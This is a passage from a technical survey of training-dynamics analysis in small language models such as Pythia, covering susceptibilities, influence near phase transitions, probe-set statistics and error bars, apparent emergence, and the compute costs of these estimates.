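where the sum runs over every context pattern *a* and continuation pattern *b*. The coefficient *s*ₐᵦ(*x*, *y*), which the team calls a propensity, is the strength of pattern *a* in the context times the strength of pattern *b* in the continuation. It depends only on the data. The factor χₐᵦ is the model's response to that pair of patterns, and χ̄ is the same for every token.

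Averaging over a dataset shows that, apart from the constant, the response matrix is a product of two matrices. The first contains the average propensities of each dataset, and the second contains the responses of each component. An experiment measures only the product. Nobody knows the full distribution of natural text, so researchers cannot calculate the modes directly and have to infer them from patterns in the measured responses.

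Gordon and colleagues give an example with three equally common contexts, all of which end in a full stop. A capitalized word always follows the first, a newline always follows the second, and either can follow the third. If the two continuations are equally likely in the third context, the decomposition has two modes. One is shared by all the contexts, and the other contrasts capitals with newlines. Working out the propensities gives:

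| Token and context | Shared–shared | Contrast–contrast | Shared–contrast | Contrast–shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital after the first context | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Newline after the second context | 0.71 | 0.87 | −0.71 | −0.87 |
| Capital after the third context | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

The first word in each column heading refers to the context pattern and the second to the continuation pattern. None of the three probes isolates a single mode. The ambiguous context contributes nothing to the contrast–contrast column because it favors neither capitals nor newlines.

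The decomposition explains why tokens might form clusters. If two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, their propensities are similar, and so are their susceptibilities. But similar susceptibilities don't necessarily mean that two tokens follow their contexts for similar reasons, because the model may not have learned to distinguish the tokens, or the measured components may not respond to the difference.

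Gordon and colleagues emphasize the matching pairs, in the first two numerical columns, and suggest that a cluster forms when one of them dominates. This can't be the whole explanation, because in their own example the matching propensities are identical for a capital after the first context and a newline after the second. Only the other pairs can separate the two. In Pythia-14M, capitals and newlines after full stops do fall into separate clusters.

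### 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

To look for such clusters, Gordon and colleagues sampled 60,000 token sequences from each of 13 Pile subsets, 780,000 in total. They measured the responses of 32 components of Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter model, and linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours. They then used a clustering program to find groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to tokens outside the group, discarding groups of fewer than 20 tokens.

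It found 510 clusters. Some separate different uses of the same token, such as asterisks for multiplication and for italics. Others combine different tokens with the same role, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject, or the letters used as variables after a multiplication sign. A language model drafted the cluster labels and people reviewed them. In most of a random sample of 30 clusters, the team judged that a single theme described more than 90% of the tokens.

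To test the clusters against another method, the team used sparse autoencoders, networks that express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. They found a matching feature for 259 clusters (50.8%). A feature counted as a match if it was unusually active on the relevant token, compared with the surrounding text, in at least 80% of the sampled contexts. Most matching features were unusually active less than 5% of the time on other clusters.

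The autoencoders came from Pythia-70M because none were available for the 14-million-parameter model. Each of the three layers searched had 32,768 features, so there were many chances to find one for a common token. A useful control would be to group random occurrences of the same tokens and measure how often those groups match a feature. If they matched nearly as often, the 50.8% would mostly reflect token identity and not finer distinctions in how the tokens are used.

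The team did control for the sampling method by replacing the localized posterior with plain Gaussian noise around the checkpoint. This produced 288 clusters, with a mean size of 567 tokens instead of 976 and less variety in the tokens they contained. Opening and closing quotation marks also no longer separated. The shape of the loss therefore seems to contribute to the results, but plain noise recovers many clusters without it.

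### Equal samples, standardized columns and shared noise

The three studies take the same number of tokens from each dataset. Common Crawl makes up about 18% of the Pile but only 7.7% of the sample, while smaller subsets get more weight than they had in training, which makes their patterns easier to find. Several of the 510 clusters concern the machine-written questions in a mathematics dataset, including one for the answers "True" and "False". Such a cluster shows that the model responds distinctively to a pattern, but its size doesn't show how common that pattern is in the training mixture.

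Equal sampling also moves the zero point, because per-token susceptibilities average zero only over the training distribution. Suppose a head's susceptibility averages 1 on prose and −3 on code, and the training text is three quarters prose and one quarter code. The average over the training text is zero. In a sample with equal amounts of each, the average is −1, so centring adds 1 to every value. A token's susceptibility of −0.5 then becomes 0.5, and its label changes from expression to suppression even though the model is the same. Researchers could avoid this by weighting the mean by the Pile's proportions, while still sampling equally to get enough examples from rare sources.

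Dividing each column by its standard deviation keeps the heads with the largest responses from dominating the analysis, but it also gives a head whose values are mostly noise the same weight as one with a clear signal.

Gordon and colleagues then subtract each token's average over all the components. This nearly removes the first principal component, which accounts for 71% of the variance in Pythia-14M, and leaves the differences between components. The subtraction is sensible for clustering, but it also removes real changes that affect every component equally. If the whole model became more sensitive to one kind of text, that transition could disappear from the matrix.

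Rare patterns are also less likely to form clusters. If only 20 tokens in the sample follow a pattern, each can have at most 19 others from that group among its 45 nearest neighbours, so at least 26 must come from outside it. A missing cluster is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't learned a rare pattern.

Using more tokens cannot remove errors from sampling the weights. The per-token estimates for both the small model and Pythia-14M used four chains of 100 draws, and successive draws are correlated. All tokens in a component's column are measured with the same draws of that component's weights, so an unrepresentative set of draws can shift thousands of tokens together and create a pattern that looks like structure.

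Baker and colleagues repeated their analysis with ten samples of 20,000 tokens per dataset and got similar principal components. This checks whether the results depend on the tokens, but checking whether they depend on the sampled weights would require repeating the analysis with new chains. The team identified the right induction heads in all four training runs, which provides some reassurance because this would be unlikely to happen by chance. They describe sampling quality as the method's main limitation and say that the effect of the sampler's settings is poorly understood.

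As with learning coefficients, those settings can reduce the influence of the data. If we ignore the sampler's automatic rescaling of each weight, the loss outweighed the pull towards the checkpoint only in directions where the curvature was above 10 in the small model (*n*β = 30, γ = 300) and above 100 in Pythia-14M (*n*β = 3, γ = 300). In flatter directions, the sampled weights are closer to the plain Gaussian noise of the control experiment.

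### Influence near a transition

The observable can also be the loss on another piece of text. The susceptibility then measures how upweighting text *i* would affect the prediction of text *j*:

influence of *i* on *j* = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ).

A negative value means that more of text *i* would help the model predict text *j*. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that this influence can change sign during training and should often peak at a transition.

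Suppose that the posterior is divided between two kinds of solution, with probabilities π and 1 − π. The covariance is then the average covariance within each solution plus

π · (1 − π) · (difference in average ℓᵢ) · (difference in average ℓⱼ).

The product π · (1 − π) is largest when both solutions are equally probable. Suppose the new solution lowers the loss by 2 nats on one text and 1 nat on the other, and the covariance within each solution is −0.3. When π is 0.1, the total covariance is −0.3 + 0.18 = −0.12, so the influence is positive and more of the first text would harm the second. When π is 0.5, the total is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, and more of the first text would help the second. The added term is largest for the texts on which the two solutions differ most, so a peak can also indicate what changes in the transition.

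Lee and colleagues tested this on a small linear network that learned the properties of animals and plants. The network first separated animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally more similar species. Upweighting "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" while it was separating animals from plants, but hindered it while it was separating mammals from birds. Influence peaked as the network began to make each new distinction.

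Retraining the network without "dog" and comparing the losses over time confirmed the changes. In another experiment, removing a data point only for short periods had the largest effect when the removal coincided with the peak in estimated influence. Because these tests don't depend on the sampler, they are good evidence for the predictions in this network.

The team measured how classes of token influenced each other in Pythia models. Influence among tokens in repeated sequences began to change near step 128, strengthened until about step 30,000 and then weakened. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training, but this soon reversed, perhaps because the models had begun to distinguish the two.

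The date for repeated sequences is hard to interpret because step 128 corresponds to about 0.27 billion tokens, well before the 2.5 to 5 billion at which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form abruptly in their models. An early stage of the circuit could explain the difference, but so could another feature that the tokens share. The class contains only repeats of uncommon pairs, so it would tend to include parts of names and technical terms. A control class of uncommon pairs without a repeat would help distinguish these explanations.

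The argument may also not apply to the estimates. The extra term appears only if the sampled weights include both solutions, but the sampler stays close to one checkpoint. If the solutions are far apart, the sampler will visit only one of them, and a measured peak must have another cause. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the link between this Bayesian account and ordinary training is the main theoretical gap.

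### Choosing data to change a model

If susceptibilities predict the effect of a shift in the data, a researcher could also use them in reverse, choosing the shift to get a desired effect. Gordon and colleagues mention this possibility and cite a 2026 preprint on it by Wang and Murfet, *Patterning Is Dual to Interpretability*. For a small shift that adds a share *h*_d of each dataset *d*, the first-order prediction for component *j* is

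change in φⱼ ≈ *n*β · Σ *h*_d · χ_dj.

One would fix the changes on the left and solve for the shares, but this is difficult because the first principal component dominates. In the second layer of the small model, the first component of the token matrix accounts for 99.14% of the variance and the second for 0.39%. The square root of their ratio is about 16, so a shift aimed at the induction pattern has roughly a sixteenth of the effect of an equally large shift aimed at the shared pattern. A modest error in the matrix could therefore lead to the wrong choice of data. A larger shift would have more effect but might take the model outside the range where a first-order prediction holds.

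An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that the timing of a shift in the data also matters. They increased the weight of repeated sequences while training a small language model. Increasing it when the induction circuit was starting to form sped up the formation of induction heads significantly more than increasing it earlier. Susceptibilities measured only at the end of training could not have identified when the circuit was starting to form. But the result may partly reflect how recent the extra weighting was, because a model can lose some of the benefit of earlier training before the circuit begins to form.

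## How large must a probe set be, and which apparent transitions are false?

A jump in a checkpoint statistic may come from a change in what the model has learned. It may also come from the particular documents in the probe set, ordinary fluctuations in the weights, the way the statistic scores answers, or a faulty checkpoint file. A larger probe set mainly reduces the error that comes from the choice of documents.

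### The same items at every checkpoint

Some tokens are much harder to predict than others. Suppose that the loss varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 3 nats, and that a researcher draws 10,000 new tokens for each checkpoint. Each average then has a standard error of 0.03 nats, and the difference between two checkpoints has one of 0.042. If both checkpoints use the same tokens, a hard token is hard both times and its difficulty mostly cancels. All that matters is how much the changes vary between tokens. If ℓᵢ is the loss on token *i*, the standard error of the average change is

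SE = √(Var(ℓᵢ,after − ℓᵢ,before) / *N*) = *s*/√*N*.

With *s* = 0.5, as in the earlier example, this is 0.005 nats. Drawing new tokens each time would require 72 times as many tokens for the same precision.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this paired comparison for any two models that answer the same questions. The variance of the difference between their scores is Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2Cov(*A*, *B*), so pairing helps more when their scores are strongly correlated across questions, as they usually are for neighbouring checkpoints of one run.

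The change in loss on the 10,000 tokens has no sampling error, because the same weights always give the same losses. The standard error describes how far that change may differ from the change on the whole probe distribution.

### Tokens from the same document

The formula assumes that tokens change independently, but a model that improves at legal language improves on many tokens of the same contract. If each document supplies *m* tokens and the changes within a document have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

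1 + (*m* − 1) · ρ.

With 1,000 tokens per document and a correlation of just 0.01, the factor is 10.99, and the standard error of 0.005 nats becomes about 0.017. Spreading the same 10,000 tokens over more documents removes most of the penalty:

| Documents | Tokens from each | Variance factor | Standard error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10.99 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.99 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.09 | 0.005 |

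The table uses the same correlation throughout. Adjacent tokens are probably more alike than distant ones, so the ten tokens should come from scattered positions.

Researchers do not have to estimate ρ. Miller's clustered standard error adds up the deviations within each document before squaring them:

SE = (1/*N*) · √( Σ_c ( Σᵢ (*d*ᵢ,c − *d̄*) )² ),

where *d*ᵢ,c is the change on token *i* of document *c* and *d̄* is the average change. With only ten documents, this estimate is itself unreliable.

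On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error of a model's score was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which repeats 250 mathematics questions in several languages, the ratio was 1.88. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. To correct for this, it resamples each question together with all its paraphrases. These methods require no new statistics, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, describes every routine it implements as decades old.

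To plan a probe set, one can use Miller's formula for the number of independent items:

*n* = (*z*_α/2 + *z*_β)² · *s*² / δ²,

where δ is the smallest change worth detecting. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the bracket is 1.96 + 0.84. Detecting a change of 0.005 nats with *s* = 0.5 then takes about 78,000 independent tokens. At 1,000 tokens per document and a correlation of 0.01, it takes about 860 documents. If every token in the probe set depends on the new skill and its loss falls by 0.5 nats, eight independent tokens are enough in principle, though the formula is only approximate for so few.

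### Fluctuations in the weights

The weights also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next, because each update follows the batch it came from. If these fluctuations move the average loss on the whole probe distribution with a variance of *v* at each checkpoint, the variance of a measured change is about

*s*² · [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] / *N* + 2*v*.

More text reduces the first term but not the second.

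*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured such fluctuations on 30 benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models varied by 1.7 percentage points over the final 30 checkpoints of training. If the fluctuations are independent and roughly normal, that range implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, or 0.6 for the difference between two checkpoints. A one-point rise between neighbouring checkpoints would then be unremarkable. More questions would average out some of this noise, since part of it comes from questions that a model only narrowly gets right or wrong.

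They also trained ten models that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in data order. Across benchmarks, the noise over the final checkpoints predicted the noise from initial weights (*R*² = 0.82), from data order (0.86) and over the whole of a single run (0.95). It therefore indicates which benchmarks are noisy without the need to train extra models. It may understate the noise earlier in training, when the learning rate is higher, so a suspected transition is better compared with the fluctuation in the quieter stretches before and after it.

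Averaging scores across neighbouring checkpoints reduces noise, and Heineman and colleagues found that it usually made comparisons between models more reliable. *MaP* (2025) merges the checkpoints before evaluating them. Both methods spread a sudden change over the whole averaging window. *MaP* also measures stability by how consistently later checkpoints score higher than earlier ones, which would count a real decline as noise. Smoothed curves help find a lasting change, but the unsmoothed curves are needed to judge how sudden it was.

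A smaller benchmark can be better than a larger one. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, 16 selected subjects distinguished differences between models from noise better than the full test did.

### Forty-one transitions from noise

Suppose a researcher plots the loss on 100 probe sets over the 154 checkpoints of a Pythia run and marks every interval between consecutive checkpoints in which the loss changes by more than three standard errors. There are 100 × 153 = 15,300 comparisons. Under normal noise, a change exceeds three standard errors in either direction with a probability of 0.27%, so the researcher would mark about 41 intervals even if the true loss had not changed on any of the probe distributions. The comparisons are not independent, but that does not affect the expected number.

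If the researcher also ignores the grouping of tokens into documents, the expected number of false alarms rises to about 5,600, because with the variance factor of 10.99, three reported standard errors are only 0.9 true ones.

Loss falls during most of training, so the researcher should test whether a change is unusually fast, not just whether the loss changed. One way is to subtract each document's average change in the neighbouring intervals from its change in the interval of interest, then calculate the clustered standard error of the result. The researcher should also set a minimum size for the difference, because a big enough probe set makes trivial changes in slope statistically significant.

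There are several ways to correct for the number of comparisons:

- The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For a 5% chance of any false alarm in 15,300 tests, the threshold rises from 3 to about 4.65 standard errors. Detecting a given change with 80% probability then takes almost four times as much text as a single test at the 5% level.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes. It suits an exploratory search, where a few false leads are acceptable.
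- A resampling test can allow for overlap between probe sets. It randomly reverses the signs of all the changes in a document, records the largest standardized change anywhere, and repeats this many times. A real change should exceed nearly all of these maxima. The test assumes that without a transition, positive and negative deviations would be equally likely.

### Separate items to find and to confirm

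Another remedy is to search for transitions on one group of documents and test the candidates on another. If the search yields 41 false candidates and each has to exceed three standard errors again in the same direction, the expected number that pass by chance should be about 0.06. The second group also gives a fairer estimate of the size of each change, because the search tends to select changes that noise has exaggerated. Each document has to go entirely into one group, because tokens from the same document share its peculiarities.

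*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) used such a split on Pythia models. Its prompts have the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". One of its statistics measures how strongly certain attention heads lower the score of the name the model is about to predict.

They started with eight checkpoints from each of four models, at steps 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 40,000, 70,000, 100,000 and 143,000. They then used discovery measurements to choose two more per model near the largest changes. Step 2,000 was one of the two for every model, and the others ranged from step 7,000 to step 120,000. They fixed this selection before examining the results on 2,000 new prompts.

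Using new prompts for the final curves prevents noise in the discovery prompts from affecting both the choice of where to look and the curves themselves. But the new prompts come from the same 30 sentence templates as the 1,000 exploratory prompts, so they do not test whether the results hold for other sentence patterns. Gupta and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole templates, and they say the intervals describe variation between prompts, not between training runs.

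New prompts also can't reveal a faulty checkpoint, because the model processes every prompt with the same weights. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports that the published file for step 116,000 of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model is wrong, and leaves out every measurement that depends on it. Other researchers could easily mistake the error for a real jump at step 116,000 and a return at step 117,000, and a confirmation set would show both changes. Gupta and colleagues likewise excluded the intermediate checkpoints of two Pythia models because they could not establish where the files came from. A jump that reverses at the next checkpoint is a good reason to check the file.

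### Jumps made by the score

The way a statistic scores answers can also produce a jump. The debate about this began with comparisons of models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many such jumps come from nonlinear or discontinuous scores, and that other scores show steady improvement on the same outputs.

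A simple calculation shows how this works, and it applies equally to checkpoints. Suppose that an answer has ten parts, that the model gets each one right with probability *a*, and that the parts are independent. The chance of an exact match is *a*¹⁰:

| Accuracy on each part | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 0.028 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 |
| 0.9 | 0.349 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 |

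The first three steps of 0.1 barely change the exact-match score, while the last raises it by 65 percentage points. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives this power law and reports that trained models improved abruptly on answers with several parts but gradually on answers with one.

Scoring only the model's most probable answer can have a similar effect. If the probability of the correct answer to a two-option question rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the score changes from wrong to right. This scoring can also add noise, and in one of Miller's examples it triples the part of the variance that repeated sampling cannot remove.

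*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation on intermediate checkpoints. On MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese test, it compared accuracy with two continuous scores, the probability of the right option and the squared error of the probabilities. All three scores began to improve once the pretraining loss fell below a certain value. This is good evidence that scoring answers as simply right or wrong did not create the turning point. But the paper plots the scores against pretraining loss rather than training steps, so the plots do not show how quickly the scores improved during training.

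A continuous score such as probability can still make a steady change look sudden. If the loss on a written answer falls steadily from 6 nats to 0, the answer's probability is only 5% at the halfway point, and nearly all of the rise comes afterwards. The log-probability would rise in a straight line. The problem is smaller for multiple-choice questions with four options, because each option's probability starts near 25%.

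*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* presents its breaks in vocabulary statistics as a reply to Schaeffer and colleagues, because several continuous measures, including word length, break at the same point in training. This agreement is useful, but the measures are not independent, since they all describe the words a model uses.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer a third explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained hundreds of small transformers on addition and tested them on numbers longer than those in training. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher with one run per size could therefore find either a jump or a smooth trend, depending on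 the seeds.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matches with a continuous score, the highest loss on any token of the answer. They also replaced the final layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, some runs learned to answer in the required format and others did not, and their losses split the same way (*p* < 0.001 against the null hypothesis of a single group). With 5%, nearly all runs failed, and above 20%, all reached about chance level or better.

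The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-analysis of leaderboard results for 1,186 finished models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. None of the 12 benchmarks showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues had described. But a benchmark average over thousands of models could hide abrupt changes on a few items and differences between individual runs.

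As of 2026, the two sides disagree less than their original claims suggest. Thresholds create false jumps, but some abrupt differences persist without them. A jump between two model sizes may reflect two different random outcomes, but this explanation does not apply to neighbouring checkpoints of one run, because they share a seed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump survives changes to the score, data subset and prompt, and whether a mechanism explains it.

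Continuous scores are often less noisy as well. Heineman and colleagues divided the spread between 25 models by the fluctuation over each model's last checkpoints. They compared the usual score with bits per byte, the negative base-2 logarithm of the right answer's probability divided by its length in bytes:

| Benchmark | Ratio with the usual score | Ratio with bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 |
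| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 |
| ARC Challenge (science) | 6.6 | 44.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 11.8 | 14.9 |

These ratios measure how well a benchmark separates different models, so the gain for detecting a change within one run may differ.

### How sudden can a change be shown to be?

After step 1,000, the published Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens. If a statistic is level up to step 40,000 and level at a different value from step 41,000, the change took at most 1,000 steps, but it could have taken ten. The formation of induction heads that Olsson and colleagues observed would last about 1,200 steps at Pythia's number of tokens per step, so it would overlap only two or three of the intervals between checkpoints.

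Uneven spacing between checkpoints can also create an apparent jump. Early Pythia checkpoints are at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at 1,000 and 2,000. If the loss falls at a constant rate per step, it falls about twice as much from 1,000 to 2,000 as from 512 to 1,000. Plotting the checkpoints at equal distances would make this look like an acceleration. Researchers should divide each change by the number of steps, or by the change in the logarithm of the step, and say which they used.

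Closer checkpoints can show that a change was more sudden than it first appeared, but they do not always make it easier to detect. If a fall of 0.05 nats is spread over ten intervals, each interval shows a fall of only about 0.005 nats, with the same noise as before. The researcher then has to compare checkpoints several intervals apart, which adds to the number of tests.

Storage need not limit how closely checkpoints can be spaced for a small model. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) first scanned each run every 100 steps, recording the losses, accuracies and a digital fingerprint of the model without saving the weights. It then repeated the run from the same seed and saved the weights only at steps selected by a rule fixed in advance. The program stopped if a fingerprint differed from the first run's. The study also dates a transition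 by the first time test accuracy reaches 95%, because some runs fell below that level again long afterwards.

### Does the transition recur with other seeds?

Confirmation items test whether a change extends to other text, but testing whether it extends to other seeds requires more training runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public resource for this. It adds nine runs for each of five Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten seeds per size, with 154 checkpoints per run. The seeds change both the initial weights and how documents are packed into batches.

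To divide training into stages, they used statistics of the weights alone. A hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few unobserved states, sorted the checkpoints into five states. The number five was the team's choice, for comparability between sizes, so the count of four transitions is not a discovery. The dates are more informative. The table gives the mean step of each transition and the variation across seeds, in thousands of steps:

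| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
| 70M | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160M | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410M | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

For the smaller models, the transition dates usually vary by a few thousand steps. The zero for the 160-million-parameter model is probably because the checkpoints are too far apart to show differences of a few hundred steps. Averaging the curves of several seeds would make even an instantaneous transition look gradual, because it happens at a different step in each run. It is better to measure the sharpness within each run, then align the curves at their transition dates before averaging them.

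The 410-million-parameter runs are much less consistent, even though the table leaves out two outliers that had loss spikes and sudden drops in performance. The outliers' weight statistics diverged from the other runs' long before their benchmark scores did. Someone with only one of the outliers might have reported a training stage that the other eight runs do not have.

Runs with similar total scores can also differ on individual items. On multiple-choice tests, chance-corrected agreement between seeds (where 1 means identical answers) peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5. Items that a model learns together in one run may therefore not be learned together in another.

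A few seeds provide only weak statistical evidence. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) compares three training runs and calls the comparison descriptive. Its exact test flips the sign of each whole run's result, which gives eight combinations, so the smallest possible one-sided *p*-value is 1/8. If a transition appears in three out of three runs, it could still, at the 95% confidence level, occur in as few as 37% of all runs. For ten out of ten, the lower bound is 74%.

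Repeating a run with new seeds also leaves the learning-rate schedule unchanged. In Pythia, the learning rate rises during a warm-up of 1,430 steps and then declines. Van der Wal and colleagues found that one measure of change in the models' representations peaked near step 2,000 and roughly followed this schedule. Several reported changes in Pythia fall between steps 1,000 and 2,000, including the improvement on ambiguous words that Rivière and Trott observed in nine seeds. The schedule might have influenced their timing in every run. Training a small model with a longer warm-up would show whether these changes then occur later.

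### What to report about the probe set

A reader can judge an apparent transition only if the report describes the search as well as the result. The following example is invented:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Source of the text | Held-out code from the pretraining mixture, chosen before plotting any curves |
| Size and grouping | 200,000 tokens, 100 from each of 2,000 files |
| Size of the change | Loss falls by 0.030 nats more than in neighbouring intervals; standard error 0.002, clustered by file |
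| Ordinary fluctuation | Standard deviation of 0.004 nats between nearby checkpoints |
| Extent of the search | 12 probe sets and 153 intervals; corrected threshold of 4.2 standard errors |
| Confirmation | A different 2,000 files suggested the change; all figures come from the confirmation files |
| Score | Per-token loss; accuracy also rises |
| Timing | Starts after step 41,000 and ends by step 42,000 |
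| Repetition | Five of five seeds, between steps 38,000 and 45,000, all with the same learning-rate schedule |

The report should also list the probe sets whose curves showed no transition, since the corrected threshold depends on how many sets the researcher tried. Publishing the average loss on each document at each checkpoint would let others recalculate the errors. For 2,000 documents and 154 checkpoints, that is only 308,000 numbers.

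## What does each extra probe set cost on a large model, and can small models help choose it?

Computing a loss curve on an extra probe set takes only forward passes, in which the model makes predictions without updating its weights. A forward pass takes about a third of the computation of a training step on the same text, because calculating the gradients takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass. Evaluating a million tokens at 100 checkpoints therefore takes about as much computation as training on 33 million tokens, or 0.003% of a run on a trillion tokens. Learning coefficients and susceptibilities take far more computation because they require losses at many sampled settings of the weights around each checkpoint.

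### Counting the sampling runs

Estimating data-refined LLCs for *K* components on *D* probe sets takes *D* × *K* sampling runs. Each combination needs its own run because the sampler follows the gradient of the loss on the chosen data. For 13 datasets and the 16 attention heads of the 3-million-parameter model, that is 13 × 16 = 208 runs.

To estimate a susceptibility, the sampler uses the pretraining mixture regardless of the probe set, so the same draws can be reused for all 13 datasets. Baker and colleagues need 17 runs, one for each of the 16 heads and one in which all the weights vary. An estimator that used only the head's own draws in every average would need just the 16 head runs.

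The number of runs exaggerates the saving, because a susceptibility also needs the loss on every probe set at every draw. Let *F* be the cost of a forward pass on one batch, *T* the cost of a training step and *C* the number of draws. Baker and colleagues estimate the cost per checkpoint as

*K* · *C* · (*T* + *D* · *F*).

The table also includes the run in which all the weights vary. It assumes that *T* = 3*F*, that every run has 100 draws with one sampling step each, and that each probe set supplies one batch the same size as the sampler's.

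| Statistic | Sampling runs | Cost of 13 probe sets | Cost of a 14th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0 | 13*F* | *F* |
| Data-refined LLC of each head | 208 | 62,400*F* | 4,800*F* |
| Susceptibility of each head | 17 | 27,200*F* | 1,700*F* |

On these assumptions, susceptibilities need about a twelfth of the runs but almost half of the computation. They save much more computation when the sampler takes many steps between draws, which makes successive draws less alike. Gordon and colleagues used 55 steps between draws for Pythia-14M and 120 to 200 for larger models. If both methods need 55 steps per draw, a 14th probe set requires 264,000*F* of computation for the LLC and still only 1,700*F* for the susceptibility.

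One might hope to reuse the mixture's draws for a data-refined LLC too, by giving each draw *w* a weight of

exp(−*n*β · [*L*(*w*, *q*′) − *L*(*w*, *q*)]).

This is the same idea as reweighting examples to match a new mixture, and it also reduces the effective sample size. If the logarithms of the weights follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the effective sample size is about e^(−σ²) times the number of draws. With *n*β = 30, a difference in loss that varies by 0.01 nats between draws gives σ = 0.3, so the effective sample size is 91% of the number of draws. If the difference varies by 0.1 nats, σ is 3, and 800 draws have an effective sample size below one.

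*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports a similar limit on reweighting random changes to the parameters of Pythia-1B. The diagnostics passed only where the inverse temperature times the spread in loss was below about one. A susceptibility avoids this problem because it describes only an infinitesimal shift from the mixture.

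### Published costs

For the 3-million-parameter model, Baker and colleagues used ten A100 GPUs for about 20 hours to calculate susceptibilities to whole datasets at 29 checkpoints, or about 7 GPU-hours per checkpoint. Calculating susceptibilities to single tokens took 16 GPUs 50 hours for one checkpoint from each of four training runs, or 200 GPU-hours per checkpoint. One forward pass gives the loss at every position in a text, but this analysis evaluated 160 texts per dataset at each draw, ten times the sampler's batch of 16.

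The same paper gives prices for two larger models, each for all 384 attention heads at a single checkpoint:

| Model | Cost per checkpoint | Cost per head |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | About $2,000 | About $5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | About $5,000 | About $13 |

At these prices, all 154 checkpoints of the 1.4-billion-parameter model would cost about $770,000, and 20 checkpoints would cost $100,000. Baker and colleagues space their checkpoints roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and say the total is usually comparable to the cost of training.

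Baker and colleagues do not say how much of the $5,000 they spent on each probe set. If it covered 13 sets, the formula gives about $310 per set with one sampling step per draw, and about $10 with 160 steps. Leaving out a probe set may therefore save very little, while leaving out half the heads saves nearly half the money. They describe having to run separate draws for each component as the main obstacle to larger models, and their preliminary work suggests that far fewer heads might be enough.

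Measuring individual components requires separate draws. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) instead used losses on a benchmark as their observables, so one set of draws could serve every observable. They studied a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores answers according to human preferences. They first divided the benchmark into three groups by difficulty, then into 15 by difficulty and subject. Both divisions contain the same items, so a researcher who stores the loss on every item at every draw can make the finer division without running the model again.

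The finer division was useful. After the team reweighted the training data using the three groups, overall accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 44.1 points on the easy items that test whether the model prefers a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal.

Ji and colleagues found that samplers with standard settings moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they kept the weights close enough to their original values to preserve the predictions, the distribution of sampled weights hardly depended on the loss.

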